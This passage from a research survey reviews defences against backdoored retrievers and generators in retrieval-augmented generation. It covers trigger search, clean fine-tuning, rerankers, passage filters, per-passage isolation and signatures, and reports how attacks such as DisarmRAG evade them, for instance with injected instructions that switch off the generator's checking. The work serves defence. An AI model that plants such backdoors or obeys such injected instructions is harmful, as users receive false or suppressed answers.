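Several of these detectors separate the two groups well, but the measure overstates their usefulness. It gives full credit to a detector that consistently scores triggered questions lower than the others, although a defender wouldn't know in advance whether to look for high or low scores. The backdoor that promotes one document made results unusually stable, so a defender looking for unstable results would have judged the triggered questions safe. For the same backdoor, Activation Clustering had an average AUROC of 68%, which is 18 points above chance, but its average distance from chance was 35 points. These averages can differ only if the detector scored triggered questions lower than the others in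 some runs. If the separation was equally strong in every run, this happened in about a quarter of them.

Some of the separation may also come from the questions' topic rather than the backdoor. Questions that contain "author" are mostly about books and writers, so their vectors might cluster together in a clean retriever too. The published results include no clean retriever for comparison.

False alarms are another difficulty when triggers are rare. A detector that catches 90% of triggered questions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 27 triggered questions and about 49 clean ones in this test set. Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker can weaken most of these signals while keeping the backdoor effective.

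Longer triggers are harder to recover. *CSO-LLM*, which studies backdoors in text classifiers, compared search methods on a one-token trigger and a three-token phrase. The older methods recovered the single token in some settings, but the gap between them and the paper's new method was largest on the phrase. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that most earlier methods need known clean or poisoned models to set their thresholds, and that none had been shown to recover the true trigger.

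Retriever backdoors can have triggers longer than a phrase. DisarmRAG's is a whole question, which Dai and colleagues consider nearly impossible to find by this kind of search. Other triggers, such as a topic or a habit of making grammatical errors, have no fixed wording to recover.

### Training the backdoor away

If a defender can't find the trigger, further training might still remove the backdoor. Xu and colleagues gave the defender 27,500 clean training pairs and tested three methods, re-encoding the corpus each time. The first was ordinary fine-tuning for 5 to 30 epochs (passes through the data). The second set the smallest 30% of eligible weights to zero before fine-tuning. The third, BPO, adds a backdoor known to the defender and then trains it out, in the hope of removing the unknown one too.

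The table gives F1 for questions without and with the trigger. For each treatment and dataset, it shows the checkpoint that did best on triggered questions. The starting scores for BPO match those of the backdoor that promotes one document, so the treatments apparently began from two different retrievers.

| Treatment | HotpotQA: without trigger | HotpotQA: with trigger | TriviaQA: without trigger | TriviaQA: with trigger |
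|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
| None (BPO tests) | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| BPO, many target documents | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| BPO, one target document | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

After fine-tuning or pruning, the trigger still lowered scores by about 29–30 points on HotpotQA and 23–24 on TriviaQA. Neither treatment improved triggered answers by even one point, and BPO made them slightly worse.

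There is little reason to expect clean training to remove a backdoor. If the trigger shifts a question's vector from $E_Q(q)$ to $E_Q(q)+d$, clean pairs constrain $E_Q(q)$ but barely constrain $d$. The attacker had also trained the retriever on 27,500 clean examples alongside the poisoned ones. If the defender used those examples, the retriever already fitted them and had little left to learn from them.

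BPO did remove the backdoor that the defender had added. In the version with one target document, that document scored higher than the correct one for all 512 training pairs examined after the first stage and for none after the second. Unlearning can therefore work well on a known trigger, but the effect didn't carry over to the unknown one. BPO's designers intended it for image classifiers, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better adaptation would work on retrievers.

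This makes trigger search valuable, since a defender who finds the trigger can train the retriever to ignore it. *InverTune* (2025) combines search and repair for encoders that match images with text, which, like retrievers, learn through a contrastive loss. Its search reconstructs the trigger within a few hundred steps. But the pixels of an image trigger can be adjusted gradually, whereas a text trigger is made of separate words, so the method may not transfer easily to retrievers.

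CAREAttack also kept most of its effect after harmless fine-tuning, but that test was easier for the attack to survive. Liu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the retriever's attention layers, so the fine-tuning never changed the feed-forward weights that the attack had edited. Full fine-tuning might have weakened the attack more, though Xu and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it.

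Backdoors in the generator can be just as persistent. Chen and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning lowered RAGLeak's success on medical conversations by at most two percentage points. They also tested three defences that inspect the generator's output. One of these, which checks for text resembling the retrieved documents, stopped every earlier attack in the comparison, but none of the three cut RAGLeak's success by more than ten percentage points.

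### A second retriever or a reranker

Instead of repairing the retriever, a defender can limit its control over which passages reach the generator. Dai and colleagues combined DisarmRAG's edited retriever with the keyword method BM25. Each passage received the score

$$r=0.3\,r_{\text{BM25}}+0.7\,r_{\text{vector}}$$

The attack still succeeded 90% of the time, and the suppressing instruction reached the top five for every question. The weights, 0.7 for the vector score and 0.3 for the keyword score, help explain why. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an instruction with a vector score of 1 and no matching keywords gets 0.7, while a genuine passage with a perfect keyword score and a vector score of 0.5 gets only 0.65. With equal weights, the genuine passage would rank higher, with 0.75 against 0.5.

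Dai and colleagues tested only one pair of weights. A stricter rule might require both retrievers to rank a passage highly. This would exclude most suppressing instructions, but also good passages that share few words with the question. It would be less effective against false passages, because these are about the question and often repeat its wording.

A reranker, which reads the question and each candidate passage together, offers similar protection if it is trustworthy. Dai and colleagues measured how one reranker scored their instruction for 50 questions. The average relevance score was 0.000 before tampering, so a clean reranker would probably have ranked the instruction at the bottom. After they edited the reranker too, the score rose to 0.999, while scores for other question–passage pairs changed by less than 0.005 on average. They didn't test a complete system, but the result suggests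 that defenders have to verify the reranker as carefully as the retriever.

Searching again with a compromised retriever may not help. *ShieldRAG* (2026) generates a candidate answer from each passage that survives a first filter, adds each candidate to the question and searches again for evidence. When the corpus is poisoned, the second search can find evidence for the correct answer. When the retriever is backdoored, though, the expanded question could still contain the trigger. Xu and colleagues' search agent kept the original question in every query, and the retriever returned the promoted document in nearly every round.

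### Filtering the passages

Filters on the retrieved text can catch an attack only if its passages look different from ordinary ones. Dai and colleagues built a filter that scores each passage on its predictability, fluency and share of content words, and removes passages whose combined score is too unusual. DisarmRAG's instruction is ordinary prose, and the attack succeeded 89% of the time with the filter in place, compared with 34% when GASLITE supplied the instruction and 43% when HotFlip did.

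Paraphrasing the question before retrieval did little better against DisarmRAG, which still succeeded 81–85% of the time because its edit responds to the question's meaning. Paraphrasing nearly eliminated the grammar-error attack described earlier, because the paraphrasing model corrects the errors that trigger it. A rare-token trigger would probably disappear too, unless the model copied it.

Another approach is to compare the retrieved passages with each other, because passages an attacker writes to support one false answer tend to be alike. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 queries under three corpus attacks. In 896 of them, the poisoned passages were closer to each other than to the genuine ones, and in 862 they all fell into a single cluster. The defence retrieves extra passages, removes duplicates, groups the rest and discards suspicious clusters.

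The pattern gets stronger as the number of poisoned passages grows, so it helps little against an attack that plants only one. The filter might still stop DisarmRAG, which causes about four false passages to be retrieved per question. Discarding them would leave no false answer for the suppressing instruction to protect. But the filter also needs genuine passages for comparison, and a backdoored retriever can push them far down the ranking.

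TrustRAG also clusters passages, and it checks them against the generator's own knowledge. It was the most effective defence Dai and colleagues tried against the original DisarmRAG, reducing the attack's success rate to 22%, close to the 18% for PoisonedRAG. When they adapted DisarmRAG to TrustRAG, its success rate rose to 72%. Defenders therefore can't rely on the 22% figure, because an attacker may know about TrustRAG.

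A filter that uses the retriever's own vectors may also fail if the retriever is backdoored. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes a defence that splits each document into $N$ fragments, embeds them separately and averages the vectors in every possible group of $k$. It retrieves once for each group and keeps the documents that appear most often. With five fragments in groups of two, a single poisoned fragment affects only four of the ten groups. This works when the retriever gives the clean fragments sensible vectors, which a backdoored retriever might not do. The defence also needs some fragments to be clean, and a passage that is false from beginning to end has none.

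A detection rate can be misleading on its own. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* reports that Activation Clustering caught 55–75% of the vulnerable code snippets planted by VenomRACG, while Spectral Signatures caught none. KillBadCode, a filter that looks for unusual tokens, caught 55–70%. However, it never flagged the attack's rare variable names, and it flagged exactly the same tokens in a clean corpus, so it had removed the planted snippets by accident.

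The study doesn't report how many clean snippets the filters removed, so even the 75% detection rate may be no better than discarding code at random. The rates are also all multiples of 5%, so each may come from just 20 snippets, ten in each of two settings. If so, a single detection would change a rate by five points.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG limits the influence of any one passage by giving the generator one passage at a time. It then combines the separate answers, either through the keywords they share or while generating the final text. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), RobustRAG provably returns accurate responses even when the attacker knows the defence, as long as the number of malicious passages stays within a set bound.

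The bound matters in a simple vote among five passages. If one is false and the other four support the correct answer, the correct answer wins four to one, but with three false passages it loses. DisarmRAG fills nearly all five places, so a guarantee that depends on a majority of uncorrupted passages can't apply.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) also offers a provable defence, which works with subsets of the retrieved passages. It assumes that an attacker can poison only a small part of the database. That is reasonable for an ordinary retriever, but with a backdoored one the attacker needs only enough passages to fill the top-k, however large the database is. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and draws three at random. The chance that all three are clean is 47% if two of the ten are malicious, and 8% if five are.

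*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, 2025) also assumes that a document's rank is some evidence of its reliability. This makes sense for web search, where companies have spent decades fighting ranking manipulation, but with a backdoored retriever it could help the attacker. In Dai and colleagues' single-target tests with Contriever and dot-product scoring, the suppressing instruction ranked first for every question.

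Isolation may help against DisarmRAG in a way its guarantee doesn't cover. The attack depends on an instruction in one passage that stops the generator from checking the others. If the generator reads each passage alone, the instruction and the false claims never appear together, and the generator can still use its own knowledge to reject each claim. The attack's success rate might then fall towards that of ordinary corpus poisoning. Dai and colleagues didn't test RobustRAG, so this is a prediction.

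DisarmRAG succeeded 82–88% of the time in tests against Self-RAG, in which the generator rates the retrieved passages and its own output. A generator's assessment of its sources offers limited protection if an attacker's instruction can influence that assessment.

Isolation also has drawbacks. The generator has to run once for each passage, and it may miss answers that depend on combining several documents. Shen reports that earlier defences of this kind struggled with long answers.

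### Separating instructions from data

A generator that treated retrieved text purely as information would not follow a suppressing instruction or a request to add a link. In Dai and colleagues' tests, prompting the generator to treat text this way wasn't enough. DisarmRAG still succeeded at least 90% of the time, compared with 46–53% for the better version of PoisonedRAG.

Developers can also train models to give retrieved text less authority than the user's request. This might withstand attacks better than a prompt, but the attack studies don't isolate its effect. Even a model that never followed instructions in retrieved text would be vulnerable to many attacks, because they don't need to give the generator instructions. TrojanRAG's passages state false facts, VenomRACG's contain flawed code, and BadRAG's articles are real but one-sided. Against such a model, DisarmRAG would probably work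 only as ordinary corpus poisoning, because its false passages would remain.

### What a signature can show

A developer can avoid many of these problems by getting the retriever from a trustworthy source. A digital signature on a model file shows who released it and that nobody has changed it since. Liu and colleagues describe attackers who compromise a model's update process or replace an open model before deployment. A signature helps against replacement, and against a tampered update if the attacker can't sign files as the model's publisher. Staying with one signed version would also prevent an attacker from adding new target questions through later updates.

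But a signature doesn't verify how the model behaves. A malicious provider can validly sign a backdoored retriever, and an honest developer can unknowingly sign one after training on poisoned data. In Clop and Teglia's attack, the victim fine-tunes the retriever, so the finished model comes from the victim's own organisation. Provenance records therefore need to cover the training data and the original model as well as the final file.

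Replacing a suspect retriever with a trusted one is guaranteed to remove the retriever's backdoor, which was not true of any purification method tested. However, the developer has to re-encode the whole corpus and may lose some accuracy in a specialised field or language. The planted passages also remain in the corpus.

### When guarding one stage is enough

A new retriever helps less if those passages still work without the backdoor. The comparisons between backdoored and ordinary retrievers give an estimate of how effective the passages would be.

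| Attack and setting | Success with backdoored retriever | Success with ordinary retriever |
|---|---|---|
| DisarmRAG, GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 94% | 39–48% |
| CAREAttack, Mistral-7B, MS-MARCO | 93% | 47% |
| CAREAttack, Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 96% | 94% |
| Clop and Teglia, Llama-3, Alzheimer's, large collection, three documents | 99% | 46% |
| Clop and Teglia, Llama-3, Alzheimer's, small collection, ten documents | 95% | 95% |

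The planted documents differed between Clop and Teglia's two conditions, so those rows are only approximate. Replacing the retriever roughly halves the attack's success in three of the settings and barely reduces it in the other two, where an ordinary retriever already finds the planted text. It would stop the attacks in *Backdoor in the Loop*, which plant no text and depend entirely on the retriever.

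Cleaning the corpus has the opposite strengths. Removing every false passage would stop DisarmRAG from supplying its chosen answer, even if the edited retriever remained, but it would not stop a retriever from hiding good evidence or promoting a genuine document. Neither measure would stop RAGLeak, whose backdoor is in the generator.

A defense in the generator can stop an attack even when the retriever returns the attacker's passage, but only if it covers that kind of passage. A generator that ignores instructions in retrieved passages may still base its answer on false claims in them, and one that checks claims against what it learned in training may accept a false claim about later events.

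Two partial defences can therefore achieve more together than either does alone. With GPT-4o mini, planted passages still succeed nearly half the time against an ordinary retriever and a checking prompt. GPT-5.2 was much better at checking, and gave the attacker's answer only 7–16% of the time in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues. For a generator like that, replacing a backdoored retriever could remove most of the remaining danger, because the attacker could no longer deliver an instruction that turns the checking off. That estimate comes from attacks with one planted passage, and several passages that agree with each other might be more persuasive.
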